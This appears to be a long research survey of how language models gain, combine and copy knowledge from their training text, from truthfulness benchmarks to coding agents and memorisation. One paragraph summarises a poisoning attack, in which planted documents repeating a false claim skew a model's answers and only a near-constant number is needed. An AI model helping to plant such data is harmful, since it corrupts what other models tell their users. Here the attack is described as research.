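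High scores need some caution, however. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The benchmark's creators replaced it with a version that offers two answers, but *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that a simple classifier can still tell true answers from false ones in that version by features of their wording, such as length, hedging and the number of negations. Small models also continue to repeat misconceptions. *TriEval* (2026) tested several models on 30 of the questions, and the questions that most often misled all of them concerned widely repeated myths, though such a small sample is only weak evidence.

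### Learning which sources tell the truth

A model can learn a misconception without losing the correct answer. Joshi and colleagues propose that models group sources by recognisable features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. They call a group's shared character a persona. Sources that are right about one subject tend to be right about others, so a model can learn to continue a text as a truthful source would.

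Joshi and colleagues tested the idea with four invented arithmetic operators, each of which had a true and a false meaning. For example, if an operator's true meaning was addition and its false meaning was subtraction, "3 op 2" might be 5 for one source and 1 for another. A label in front of each equation identified its source. In one corpus, two sources nearly always used the true meanings of all four operators and a third nearly always used the false ones. In the other corpus, each of these three sources was truthful about only two operators. Both corpora also had four more sources that each used only three of the operators, and the researchers tested what the model would predict for these sources on the fourth.

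In the corpus with consistently truthful sources, the model predicted true answers about the fourth operator for a new source that had been truthful about the other three. In the mixed corpus, it predicted false answers for the same source, because the most similar source in that corpus was wrong about the fourth operator. Both corpora contained the operator's true meaning, but the model could generalise it reliably only when truthful sources had something in common.

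In the first corpus, classifiers could recover both the true and the false answer from the model's internal activations, whichever source the equation named. This suggests that the model computed both answers and then selected one to output. If large language models do the same, later training only has to change which answer they output, not teach them the truth about each misconception.

Joshi and colleagues found some support for this when they fine-tuned Alpaca, a chat model built on Meta's LLaMA, on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions. On the remaining questions, which concerned unrelated facts, the proportion of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10%, and fine-tuning on ordinary trivia did not raise it. But Alpaca may partly have learned to answer "no", which is often right in TruthfulQA. On 83 questions from another collection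 of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, although training on false answers lowered it to 31%.

### How often web text contradicts the right answer

Misconceptions may be exceptions in a corpus that is mostly right about the questions it covers. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, looked for evidence of this in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text for pretraining. They took exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, searched for documents with matching keywords, and used OpenAI's GPT5-mini to classify whether each document supported or refuted the correct answer. For astronomy, an average of 2.03 documents supported the answer and 0.14 refuted it. The ratio was similar for college biology and medical genetics. For world religions, an average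 of 5.89 documents supported the answer and none refuted it.

These numbers are reassuring about textbook knowledge, but they don't extend to everything people write about. Mohri and colleagues chose subjects for their rare keywords, and exam questions rarely concern popular myths. The averages also rest on few documents, because more than 90% of the matching astronomy documents neither supported nor refuted the answer. A language model classified the documents. Mohri and colleagues call the count a very brief study and expect models trained on unfiltered web text to still learn some inaccuracies.

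The total number of false documents in a corpus matters less than the number on a particular subject. Mohri and colleagues describe a simplified model of a large, well-trained network in which the probability of an answer is the proportion of training examples that give it, with each example weighted by its similarity to the question. In this model, a falsehood can be extremely rare in the corpus and still be the most likely answer if most of the few relevant documents repeat it.

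An attacker can create such a local majority by publishing documents that all make the same false claim. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which Krestnikov cites, reports that an attack needs nearly the same number of planted documents however large the corpus is, so the fraction needed shrinks as the corpus grows.

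## How the prompt tells the model what quality to imitate

Even when a model is trained on a lot of bad code, the quality of its output depends on the prompt. During training, the model learns which continuations are likely after a particular beginning. Careful and careless programmers start their files differently, so a prompt that looks like the start of careful work is likely to lead to more careful work, while an obvious mistake in the prompt makes further mistakes more likely. This dependence on context, known as conditioning, can make a model's output better than the average of its corpus, even at temperature 1. It can also make a model write worse than it is able to.

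### Inferring the author from the text

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 program files, 100 of them by experts. Of the experts' files, 60% check their input for errors, but only 10% of the others do. That makes 60 expert files and 90 others, so experts wrote 40% of the files that check their input. Bayes' rule states this in general form:

P(expert | sign) = P(sign | expert) × P(expert) / P(sign)

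Other signs change the probability in the same way. If half of the experts' files use descriptive names, compared with 10% of the others, a file with both the input check and descriptive names has a 77% chance of being an expert's. If the file also has a visible bug of a kind that occurs in 5% of expert files and 40% of the others, the chance falls to 29%. The arithmetic is easier with odds, which start at 1 to 9. The input check multiplies them by 6, the names multiply them by 5, and the bug divides them by 8.

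What comes next in the file depends on who is writing. If g(i|x) is the probability that source i wrote the context x, then a model that has learned the corpus perfectly gives each continuation y the probability

m(y|x) = Σ g(i|x) fᵢ(y|x)

This is the average over sources that explained voting, except that the weights now depend on the context instead of all being 1/k. Suppose the file is about to query a database, and that experts write a secure query 90% of the time and other programmers 30% of the time:

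| Signs in the context | Chance that an expert is writing | Chance that the next query is secure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 36% |
| Input check | 40% | 54% |
| Input check, good names | 77% | 76% |
| Input check, good names, visible bug | 29% | 48% |

With greedy decoding, a sign of quality in the prompt either changes the model's output or has no effect. If the insecure queries all take the same form, the model writes a secure query after the two good signs and an insecure one once the bug appears in the prompt.

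These figures assume that the signs are independent within each group of programmers. In practice, someone who checks their input probably also chooses good names, so the second sign should count for less. A network can arrive at the same probabilities without explicitly applying Bayes' rule, by matching how often each continuation follows each kind of opening. But most long prompts never occurred in the training text, so the network has to generalise from similar ones and may give the signs the wrong weight.

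### Subject matter as a sign of expertise

A text's subject can also indicate who is likely to be right, as it did for the lawyer and the cryptographer who each wrote only about their own field. Abreu and colleagues call it skill selection when a model outperforms its sources for this reason.

A model can outscore its sources even when they specialise only partly. Suppose two people write equal amounts about two topics. Each knows a different topic, is always wrong about the other, and devotes 90% of their writing to the one they know. On a test split evenly between the topics, each person scores 50%. But 90% of the text on each topic comes from the person who knows it, so a model that copies the mixture scores 90%, even at temperature 1.

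For two sources a and b, let rₐ(x) and r_b(x) be the rewards they can expect on question x. The model's expected reward is the average of the two, weighted by g(a|x) and g(b|x). To outperform a, the model needs the average of g(b|x)(r_b(x) − rₐ(x)) over the test questions to be positive. To outperform b, it needs the average of g(a|x)(rₐ(x) − r_b(x)) to be positive. Adding the two requirements gives the condition that Abreu and colleagues prove:

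E[(rₐ(x) − r_b(x)) (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

On the whole, the better source on a question must be the one who wrote more about it. In the example, the product is 1 × 0.8 on one topic and (−1) × (−0.8) on the other, so the average is 0.8.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a sum can be positive even when one of its two parts is negative. Suppose a is right about everything, b is wrong about everything, and a wrote 90% of the text on every topic. The average is again 0.8, but the model scores 90%, below a's 100%.

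Lowering the temperature can strengthen skill selection or undo it. Suppose ten writers each know a different one of ten topics, devote 40% of their writing to it and spread the rest evenly over the other nine. The expert on each topic then wrote 40% of the text about it, so a model trained on all the text is right 40% of the time at temperature 1, compared with 10% for each writer. Greedy decoding (temperature 0) raises the model's accuracy to 100% if the nine non-experts all make different mistakes, but lowers it to zero if they share a misconception.

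Abreu and colleagues tested skill selection with their invented facts, using sources that each knew only 1% or 10% of them. If a source was right about a proportion s of the facts in a field, it wrote down each fact in that field with probability αs + (1 − α). At α = 1, a source never wrote about a field it knew nothing about, and at α = 0.8 it wrote down each fact in such a field with probability 0.2. The model's accuracy rose with α and was almost perfect with enough sources.

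Specialisation clearly helped, but the wrong facts in this experiment were random replacements, so some of the improvement probably came from errors averaging out. The experiment doesn't test the harder case, in which the non-experts share a misconception.

### A chess model that estimates the players' skill

Chess players' ratings also let researchers check whether a network estimates an author's skill from the text alone. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two networks, with 25 and 50 million parameters, to predict the text of 16 million human games from Lichess. The text contained only the moves.

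Karvonen then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses weighted sums of a network's internal activations, to tell whether the player with the white pieces was rated below 1550 or above 2050. The probe used activations from turns 25 to 35. It was right 90.5% of the time for the larger network, while a probe on an untrained network of the same size was right 69.3% of the time, so training accounts for only part of the accuracy. The task also excluded the middle of the rating range, which contained most of the games. A probe that predicted the exact rating instead was off by an average of 150 points, compared with 215 for an untrained network.

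A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Karvonen also changed the activations and watched how the network played. He averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players. He then added the difference, a "skill vector", to the network's activations throughout each game. The opponent was Stockfish 16 at its lowest level, which plays at a rating of about 1300. The larger network played 5,000 games in each condition, and a draw counted as half a win:

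| Start of the game | Win rate, unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Twenty random moves look like those of very weak players, and the probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. Karvonen suggests that the network therefore then predicts the moves of weak players. Adding the skill vector multiplied its win rate by 2.6. The vector contains no information about the position on the board, so the network must already have been able to play better than it did.

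However, the vector didn't restore the network's normal win rate. Random moves also produce positions unlike those in human games, and the network may simply play these badly. The probe could also have been responding to the unusual positions, since it was trained only on ordinary games.

From the normal starting position, the vector added only 2.7 percentage points. The average rating in the training games was 1690, which Karvonen believes is higher than the network can play. If so, the network was already imitating players better than itself, and a signal to imitate even better ones couldn't help much. Even this small gain may be slightly inflated, because he tried several strengths and positions for the vector and reported the best result. Subtracting the vector showed that it was much easier to make the network play worse.

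### Completing buggy code

Mistakes in a user's code can lead a model to imitate low-skill programming. OpenAI's Codex was a GPT model fine-tuned on code from GitHub, a site where programmers publish their work. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that Codex wrote worse code after prompts with subtle bugs than after clean ones. The bugs were common mistakes, such as a count that is off by one or a single wrong character, and the buggy code often ran without an error message. The gap was wider for larger models, and instructing the model to write correct code narrowed it only slightly.

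The OpenAI researchers considered whether the buggy prompts made Codex's code worse only because they were unlike its training data. They doubted that this mattered much, since GitHub contains plenty of poor code. They thought Codex was continuing each prompt the way its training text would continue, whether or not that helped the user. Codex also wrote worse code with no examples in the prompt than with good ones, which is consistent with good examples being a sign of a skilled author.

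*Inverse Scaling* (2023) gives the same explanation, that buggy code in the corpus tends to be followed by more bugs. But it also points out that larger versions of Codex wrote more correct code than smaller ones even after buggy prompts. The improvement was smaller than after clean prompts, so the quality of the prompt made more difference to the larger models.

A later experiment found a much larger drop, but it is weaker evidence of imitation than the size of the drop suggests. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, took solutions to short Python exercises and replaced one operator with its opposite, such as plus with minus. They cut each solution off after the change and had four models of up to 6 billion parameters complete it. The completed programs passed the tests 41.1% to 54.9% of the time with the original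 code and 0.5% to 3.1% of the time with the altered code. The models did better than they had with the altered code when they saw only the description of the exercise and no code, passing 3.9% to 9.3% of the time.

One exercise asks for a function that reports whether a bank balance ever falls below zero. The altered code subtracts each deposit instead of adding it. The usual ending, which tests whether the balance is negative, then gives the wrong answer. The function still works if the ending tests whether the balance is positive instead.

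Dinh and colleagues found that in 90% of the cases where the strongest of these models failed, its common completions were the same as for the original code. A model imitating a careless programmer would have changed its output in response to the altered code. The test also exaggerates the damage, because the researchers kept only changes that made the original ending fail.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, tested seven models on 546 bugs that developers of open-source Java projects had later fixed. They gave each model the code before the faulty line and compared the line it wrote next with the buggy and fixed versions. GPT-4 completed 12.27% of these lines correctly, compared with 29.85% of ordinary lines. On average, 44.44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones, and for GPT-4o the figure was 82.61%.

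The code before the faulty line didn't have to contain any mistakes, so the prompts may not have looked like a careless author's work. The models may have memorised the buggy versions, or the lines may be easy for anybody to get wrong. Guo and colleagues also judged the completions by their similarity to the two known versions, without running them, so a correct line written differently might not count.

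### Coding agents in insecure projects

Programmers now often use coding agents, which are language models with tools to read, edit and run a project's files. An agent chooses much of its own context by deciding which files to read, so the quality of the existing code can affect its work even if the user's request contains no mistakes.

Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents identical tasks in projects that differed only in the security of the existing code. For 96 of the tasks, the agent had to write a new web application alongside existing ones that were either secure or insecure. The researchers also ran these tasks with no existing applications. They then tested whether each new application worked and attacked it with known exploits. Compared with having no existing applications, insecure ones lowered the share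 of new applications that were both correct and secure by 3.4% on average, while secure ones raised it.

The effect was much larger in five real projects written in C and C++, languages in which a missing check can let a program read or overwrite the wrong part of its memory. Sun and colleagues removed code from a place with a known flaw of this kind and had agents write a replacement. When similar code elsewhere in the project lacked the necessary check, the share of secure replacements was 35.4% lower on average than when it contained the check. Every agent, including ones based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote less secure code when the existing code was insecure.

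Unlike in the Codex result, the agents seem to have copied particular solutions from code that resembled their task, rather than concluding from flawed code that they should write like careless programmers. In one comparison, the neighbouring applications had flaws of a kind that couldn't occur in the new one, and the new application's security barely changed. If flawed code lowered the skill that an agent imitated, any serious flaw should have made the new application less secure.

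The agents' explanations also support this. When asked why they had written the vulnerable code, they cited similar code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases. These explanations may not describe what caused the agents' choices, so the comparison with irrelevant flaws is better evidence.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, found a similar preference for nearby examples when the choice had nothing to do with quality. Their agents added a function to a small task-management program and chose between two equally correct options, such as returning an identifier as a number or as text. In projects without examples, all four agents preferred the same option in each of six such choices. When all the existing code used the other option, they used that option in 359 of 360 trials.

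The location of the examples mattered more than their number. The agents adopted the less usual option in 96% of trials when the three example files dealt with tasks, as the new function did, but in only 4% when the files dealt with projects. However, Zhu and colleagues had told the agents to follow the conventions of the existing code, so the results partly measure how well the agents follow instructions.

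A good example in the prompt may not be enough to make a model write secure code. *SoK* (2025) describes a test with 200 functions from real software, each in a vulnerable and a repaired version. Models that saw the repaired version reproduced vulnerabilities at least as often as models that saw the vulnerable one. However, repairs often change only a line or two, so the two prompts may have been too similar to produce a difference.

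### Quality labels in the training text

Developers can tell a model explicitly what quality to imitate instead of leaving it to infer this from indirect signs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* suggests, as a direction for further work, labelling the training code by quality and then including the "high quality" label in every prompt.

In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) labelled pretraining text by toxicity. They divided a corpus into passages of 2,000 tokens and scored each with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier. They put a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post" before most passages with very low scores and a corresponding warning before most passages with high scores, leaving about 65% of the corpus unlabelled. They then trained models of 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters on the result.

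The researchers generated 25 continuations for each of about 100,000 prompts and counted how often at least one was toxic. With the non-toxic label in front of the prompt, this happened 61% less often than with ordinary training. They also trained models on a corpus in which they had replaced the most toxic passages with harmless ones, but this reduced toxicity by only 17%. Labelling didn't lower the models' scores on five standard language benchmarks.

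The replacement affected only 4% of the corpus, so the models still learned from passages with middling scores. But the non-toxic label appeared only on passages from the cleanest third, so including it in a prompt leads the model to imitate those passages rather than the whole corpus. When Prabhumoye and colleagues left the label out of the prompt, most of the reduction disappeared, which shows that the training had taught the models to produce cleaner text when given the label, not to write more cleanly in general. The researchers acknowledge that someone who wants toxic text can use the other label.

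The labels also depend on the classifier. Perspective API provided both the labels and the final scores, so the models may partly have learned to produce text that it scores well. Prabhumoye and colleagues cite evidence that its scores agree closely with human ratings, but also that it is biased against marginalised groups. The problem is likely to be harder for code, because a classifier can detect an insult from its wording but may miss a subtle bug.

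A label can also identify a source without rating it. The labels in Joshi and colleagues' experiment with invented arithmetic operators did this, so nobody had to mark any source as truthful. Users would still have to know which source's label to put in the prompt.

### Asking for expert work

Users often try to get better answers by telling a model that it is an expert. Unlike a label added on purpose, this phrase relies on whatever connection it already has with quality in the training text. If it comes before 2% of expert texts and 1% of others, it doubles the odds that an expert is writing, which raises a 10% chance to about 18%. If the rest of the prompt has already raised the chance to 95%, the phrase adds only about two percentage points. Fine-tuning can strengthen the connection by training the model to follow instructions, but it may also make the model answer like a skilled writer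 by default, so that adding the phrase makes less difference.

Such a prompt can only select from what the model can already write. Karvonen's skill vector had the same limit. It helped a lot when random moves had made the network play below its ability, but very little from the normal starting position.

In the coding experiments, general requests for good work had limited effects. Telling Codex to write correct code helped only a little. Sun and colleagues found that reminders about security and warnings to be careful with existing code reduced the copying of vulnerabilities but didn't stop it. An instruction to follow the existing style increased the copying.

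Specific instructions worked much better in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues. In one test, all the existing code used one option and the researchers wanted the other. Without guidance, the agents never produced a working function with the desired option. They succeeded in 38 of 60 trials when given an example of it, and in 59 when given a written rule that named it and gave it priority over the existing code. This was an easier problem than security because the rule told the agents exactly what to write, whereas a request to be careful leaves them to work out which parts of the existing code they shouldn't copy.

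Agents may be able to find some of these flaws if users ask them to review their work. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to look for bugs in their own vulnerable code right after writing it, the agents found the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. But the researchers tested only vulnerable code, so they didn't measure how often agents would raise false alarms.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) is less encouraging about such reviews. In that study, agents worked through chains of 20 requests taken from the histories of real projects. They could complete most of the requests individually but only about half of the chains, in which each request built on their own earlier work. Agent-written code that had passed verification was nearly as good a basis for further work as human code, so the failures came from mistakes the agents hadn't noticed. When asked to review work, the agents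 could barely distinguish correct work from incorrect work. A single outside message that something was wrong recovered part of the loss, but a fresh start without that message did not.

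## How models combine knowledge and skills from different documents

Voting and conditioning help a model choose among answers that its sources already gave, but they don't help with a question that no source could answer alone. Suppose one person knows that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another knows that Morrathis Voidstrider heads the government there. Neither knows who governs the place where Glimmerhold died, but someone who has read what both wrote can work it out. The names come from a world invented by Abreu and colleagues, who use the term "skill generalisation" for cases where a model outperforms its sources by combining what they know.

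### Two facts from two sources

Abreu and colleagues tested this with sources that each covered one field and contained only true sentences, so the model had no errors to remove. They fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on 6 million paragraphs of single facts. To teach it the form of a two-step answer, they added 80,000 sentences that each joined two facts from the same field. The test questions joined facts from different fields.

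The model completed single facts almost perfectly but answered only 34% of the test questions correctly. Some of those answers could have come from shortcuts. Naming something that appears in a training sentence with the starting entity would be right 8.7% of the time, and giving the most common answer of the right type, such as the most frequent birthplace, would be right 20% of the time. The model did better than either shortcut, so it seems to have combined some facts, but not many.

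Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step training sentences. Abreu and colleagues explain this by comparing two lookup tables. A model that memorises two-step facts needs an entry for each one, while a model that combines facts needs only the single facts and a procedure for chaining two lookups. If training favours simpler solutions, it should favour combining facts once the two-step examples outnumber the single facts by more than the number of entries that would take up as much space as the procedure. The number of two-step facts can grow quickly, because three facts leading to an entity and four leading away from it combine into 12 two-step facts.

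In the experiment, the 80,000 two-step sentences outnumbered the 54,500 single facts, but the model still failed on two-thirds of the questions. Either chaining facts is difficult for a network, or training favors simple solutions only weakly. Describing the same entities in several styles raised accuracy only to 37%.

Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised accuracy to over 60%. The model computes each token in one pass through a fixed series of layers. To answer immediately, it has to find both Galadron Abyss and the head of its government in the same pass. If it writes "Galadron Abyss" first, the name becomes part of the context, and the model then only has to recall who heads that government. Each of these facts is stated in one of its sources.

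### Combining facts without writing the step

Press and colleagues (2023) define the "compositionality gap" as the share of two-step questions that a model gets wrong even though it can answer each step separately. According to Abreu and colleagues, Press and colleagues found that the gap doesn't shrink as models grow. Abreu and colleagues also cite evidence that larger models get better at recalling the first fact a question requires but not the second.

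Real facts make such tests hard to interpret. A model that names Yoko Ono as the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" may have read pages that mention the song and both people, so it may not have combined facts from separate documents. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by inventing characters. In one document, Russ's spouse is Hay, and in another, Hay was born in a city named Showing. The model had to name the birthplace of Russ's spouse without writing anything else.

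The researchers fine-tuned four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 693 such pairs of facts and on two-step answers for 450 of the pairs. For the other 243 pairs, the models recalled the individual facts perfectly and did well on two-step questions when they wrote out the intermediate step, but they did no better than chance when they didn't write it out.

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model fails because a network represents a name differently when it is about to write it than when it looks up facts about it. Writing the name out would get around that mismatch. The order of the layers does not seem to be enough to explain the failure. A network can use one fact to look up another only if it retrieves the first in an earlier layer, but if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should be around 50%. The model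 also still failed when Balesni and colleagues forced the right order by training one group of layers on the first facts and a later group on the second.

However, Llama 3 8B could sometimes combine two invented facts if they appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. It could also combine an invented fact with one it knew from pretraining. For example, it learned that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python and then had to say who created Kevin's favourite language. Over 17 sets of such facts, it was right about 20% of the time. It recalled the invented facts almost perfectly and the real ones about 65% of the time, so it would have scored about 65% if it had always combined them correctly. Balesni and colleagues can't explain why learning one of the facts in pretraining helps so much.

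Training on two-step text seems to help only with the people or things that text mentions. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models correctly answered 97% of questions about single facts, but only about 1% of questions that required two steps, such as finding the birthday of somebody's friend. The researchers then added two-step statements about some of the people to the pretraining text. The best of nine versions correctly answered 76% of new two-step questions about those people. For everyone else, accuracy stayed at 1% to 2% in all nine. Karmim and colleagues think the models learned associations between particular people, not a general method of combining facts. In the experiment by Abreu and colleagues,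 the entities in the test questions may have appeared in other two-step sentences, which could partly explain why their model did better.

Models can fail to combine facts even when the prompt contains them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test with three sentences that give people's birth years, three that state who shares a birth year with whom, and a question that requires combining one of each. Models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on as many as 1 trillion tokens, mostly scored near the 33.3% expected from guessing. When the prompt contained no other text, only the 8-billion-parameter models of the standard design differed from that figure by more than five percentage points.

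Some commercial models do much better. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested models available at the start of 2026 on questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age when he died. (He was 86, so the answer is radon.) Without writing any reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%, better than the later Opus 4.5. The companies don't publish their training text, so nobody can rule out every shortcut, but few web pages are likely to connect Tesla's age with the periodic table.

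So language models can combine information from different documents without writing out their reasoning, though this is difficult. Most current systems can also write out their reasoning before they answer, which avoids the difficulty as long as they produce the right intermediate step.

### Facts that no document states

The training text states both facts needed for a two-step question, but a model can also infer a fact that the text only implies. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on sentences about the distances and directions between real cities and places with labels such as "City 50337". According to one sentence, City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney, so it could be anywhere on a large circle around Sydney. A second distance normally leaves at most two possible points, and a third leaves only one, in this case Paris.

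When asked which city a label stood for, the fine-tuned models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. The training sentences mentioned only cities at least 2,000 km from the labelled one, so no single sentence came close to identifying the city. The models could identify it even though the distances contained added noise that made them all slightly wrong.

GPT-3.5 failed at this task when the researchers put up to 200 of the sentences in its prompt instead of training it on them, and didn't let it write out its reasoning. They conclude that the fine-tuned models had probably worked out the locations during training, rather than recalling the distances when asked.

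In another task, the models saw only inputs and outputs of a function, such as 19 and 6 for division by 3, rounded down. They could often write the function's definition but had trouble with more complicated formulas. In a third task, the models saw individual flips of biased coins. Distinguishing with 90% confidence between a coin that lands heads 70% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time takes at least 122 flips. The models couldn't state the bias accurately, but in 22 of 24 runs with GPT-3.5, the model's probabilities showed which of the two coins it had trained on.

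These experiments support Cunningham's claim that a model can work out something none of its sources contained. However, they made the inference easier than it would be in pretraining. Each hidden city had about 5,000 training examples, all using the same label for it, whereas clues on the web are scattered among irrelevant pages and use different names for the same thing. When the researchers mixed the outputs of two functions without naming either, the models identified the pair more often than chance but did poorly. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task the researchers gave to both.

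### Counting combinations of skills

Skills can combine as well as facts. For example, a writer might need to use a metaphor, commit a deliberate fallacy and keep to a topic, all in two sentences. With 1,000 skills, there are about 41 billion possible sets of four, and a corpus seems unlikely to contain examples of them all. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) summarises a theory by Arora and Goyal (2023) of how models learn such combinations, which treats each piece of text as a random combination of skills. Under that assumption, as a model's loss falls, it gets better at using sets of skills, including many that never occurred together in its training text. Roughly, a model ten times larger can handle sets twice as large.

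Yu and colleagues built a test around this idea. They drew random sets from a list of 101 language skills and asked models to write a few sentences on a random topic, using every skill in the set. For example, GPT-4 had to use a metaphor, a statistical argument, a self-serving bias and everyday physics in a passage about duelling. It wrote as a boastful duellist who called the fight a "dance with steel" and said he was as certain to win as an object is to fall.

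The number of possible sets doesn't by itself show that such a text is new, because one passage can use many skills and so cover many sets at once. Yu and colleagues therefore estimated how many passages a corpus would contain for each combination. If a typical skill occurs in a fraction s of passages, a typical topic occurs in a fraction t, and the corpus has L passages, then a combination of k skills and a topic should occur about

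sᵏ × t × L

times. From a public corpus, they put s at no more than 1.44%, t at 0.22% and L at 50 billion. The table applies these figures to sets of different sizes and compares them with the strictest version of the test. That version left out the most common skills and gave no credit for a skill if the text mentioned it by name.

| Skills in the set | Passages per combination, at most | Full marks, GPT-4 | Full marks, GPT-3.5 Turbo |
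|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23,000 | 95% | 40% |
| 3 | 330 | 66% | 4% |
| 4 | 5 | 48% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 12% | 0% |
| 6 | 0.001 | 8% | not tested |

By these estimates, GPT-4 could have seen examples of most of the sets of four skills, but at most 7% of the sets of five can have appeared with their topic. GPT-4 succeeded on 12% of the sets of five, so at least five of every twelve successes must have been new combinations. For sets of six, nearly all the successes must have been new combinations.

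The calculation assumes that skills occur independently, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs. If some passages, such as speeches and debates, use many skills at once, the corpus could cover more combinations than they estimated. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's training text, so the researchers used the public corpus in its place. The last two percentages come from fewer than 100 combinations each. The researchers counted the best of three attempts at each combination, and GPT-4 itself graded the attempts, though they checked some of its grades.

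If the estimates are roughly right, GPT-4 could combine familiar skills in a way its training text had not shown. This is still a modest kind of originality. The prompt named every skill, with a definition and an example, so the model didn't have to work out which skills would be useful. It also failed on most sets of five skills.

### Tracing answers to training documents

Counting can show that some outputs are probably new, but it can't identify the documents that a model learned from. The direct way to measure a document's effect would be to remove it, train the model again, and see how the probability of an answer changes. Nobody can do that for millions of documents, so researchers estimate the effect with influence functions. The calculation has three steps:

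1. Find the direction in which the document pushes each of the model's parameters during training.
2. Estimate how far the parameters would move in that direction if the document counted slightly more, given that the rest of the corpus holds them in place.
3. Calculate how much that movement would change the log-probability of the answer.

In symbols, the influence is

−∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L

where ∇L is the slope of the document's loss, ∇f is the slope of the answer's log-probability, and H describes how sharply the loss on the whole corpus curves. Suppose a model has a single parameter. Raising it by one unit lowers the document's loss by 2 and raises the answer's log-probability by 3, and the curvature is 4. The document's influence is then 3 × 2 ÷ 4 = 1.5. For a real network, H is far too large to compute, so researchers approximate it.

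In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied the method to two models by the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they ranked 5 million passages of its pretraining text by their influence on its answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The factual questions included the height of the tallest mountain and the year the Beinecke Library opened. The mathematical ones were simple tasks, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line through two points, and the models wrote out their steps.

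For 55% of the factual questions, at least one of the 500 most influential passages for the smaller model contained the answer. For the larger model the figure was 30%, which Ruis and colleagues attribute to its more obscure questions. For the mathematical questions, the figure was 7.4% for the smaller model and zero for the larger one, although the researchers found steps of the solution in less influential passages from the sample for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions.

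Passages that influenced one slope question tended to influence the others, even though the numbers were different. Many of these passages showed a method. For every slope question, at least one of the 100 most influential passages for the larger model explained how to calculate a slope, either as a formula or in code. One was a JavaScript function that divides the difference between two y-coordinates by the difference between the x-coordinates.

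A page can help a model solve a problem that the page doesn't mention. Passages from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, were ten times more common among the most influential passages than in the whole sample. But code was also overrepresented among the passages that most reduced the probability of the models' mathematical answers, and Ruis and colleagues don't know what distinguishes helpful code from harmful code.

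The 5 million passages are a small part of the models' training data, so the sample could have missed a rare page with the exact solution. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, since a model would hardly need rare pages to subtract and multiply small numbers. The conclusion covers only school mathematics that the models could already do reliably, and the method ignores the effect of fine-tuning.

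### How much text models copy

A simpler way to look for copying is to search the training text for the words a model writes. Researchers count n-grams, which are runs of n words or tokens, and call one novel if it doesn't occur in the training text. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) found that most runs of five or more words in the output of early language models were novel. The models copied shorter runs more often. In models trained on a collection of Wikipedia articles, 2% to 3% of word pairs were novel, compared with 6% in articles kept out of training. For runs of more than six words, the models' text was more novel than the held-out articles.

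Merrill and Elazar (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, found the reverse in Pythia, a family of open models. Pythia's text was more novel than human text for runs of up to four tokens, but less novel for longer ones. The studies used different models and training text, so neither gives a general figure for how much language models copy.

Merrill and Elazar also found that larger models and more restrictive sampling produce less novel text. Lowering the temperature may therefore bring a model's wording closer to its training text.

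A short match with existing text is weak evidence of copying because people also reuse common phrases, but a long match is much less likely to be a coincidence. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested models by giving them 50 tokens from a book and calculating the probability that they would continue with exactly the next 50. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 90%, the whole continuation has a probability of 0.5%. At 99% per token, it rises to about 60%. A high probability for the whole continuation therefore means that the model gives nearly every correct token a probability close to 100%.

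Most models showed little memorisation of most of the 200 books tested. But the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and 3.1 appeared to have memorised most of several books, and all of a few.

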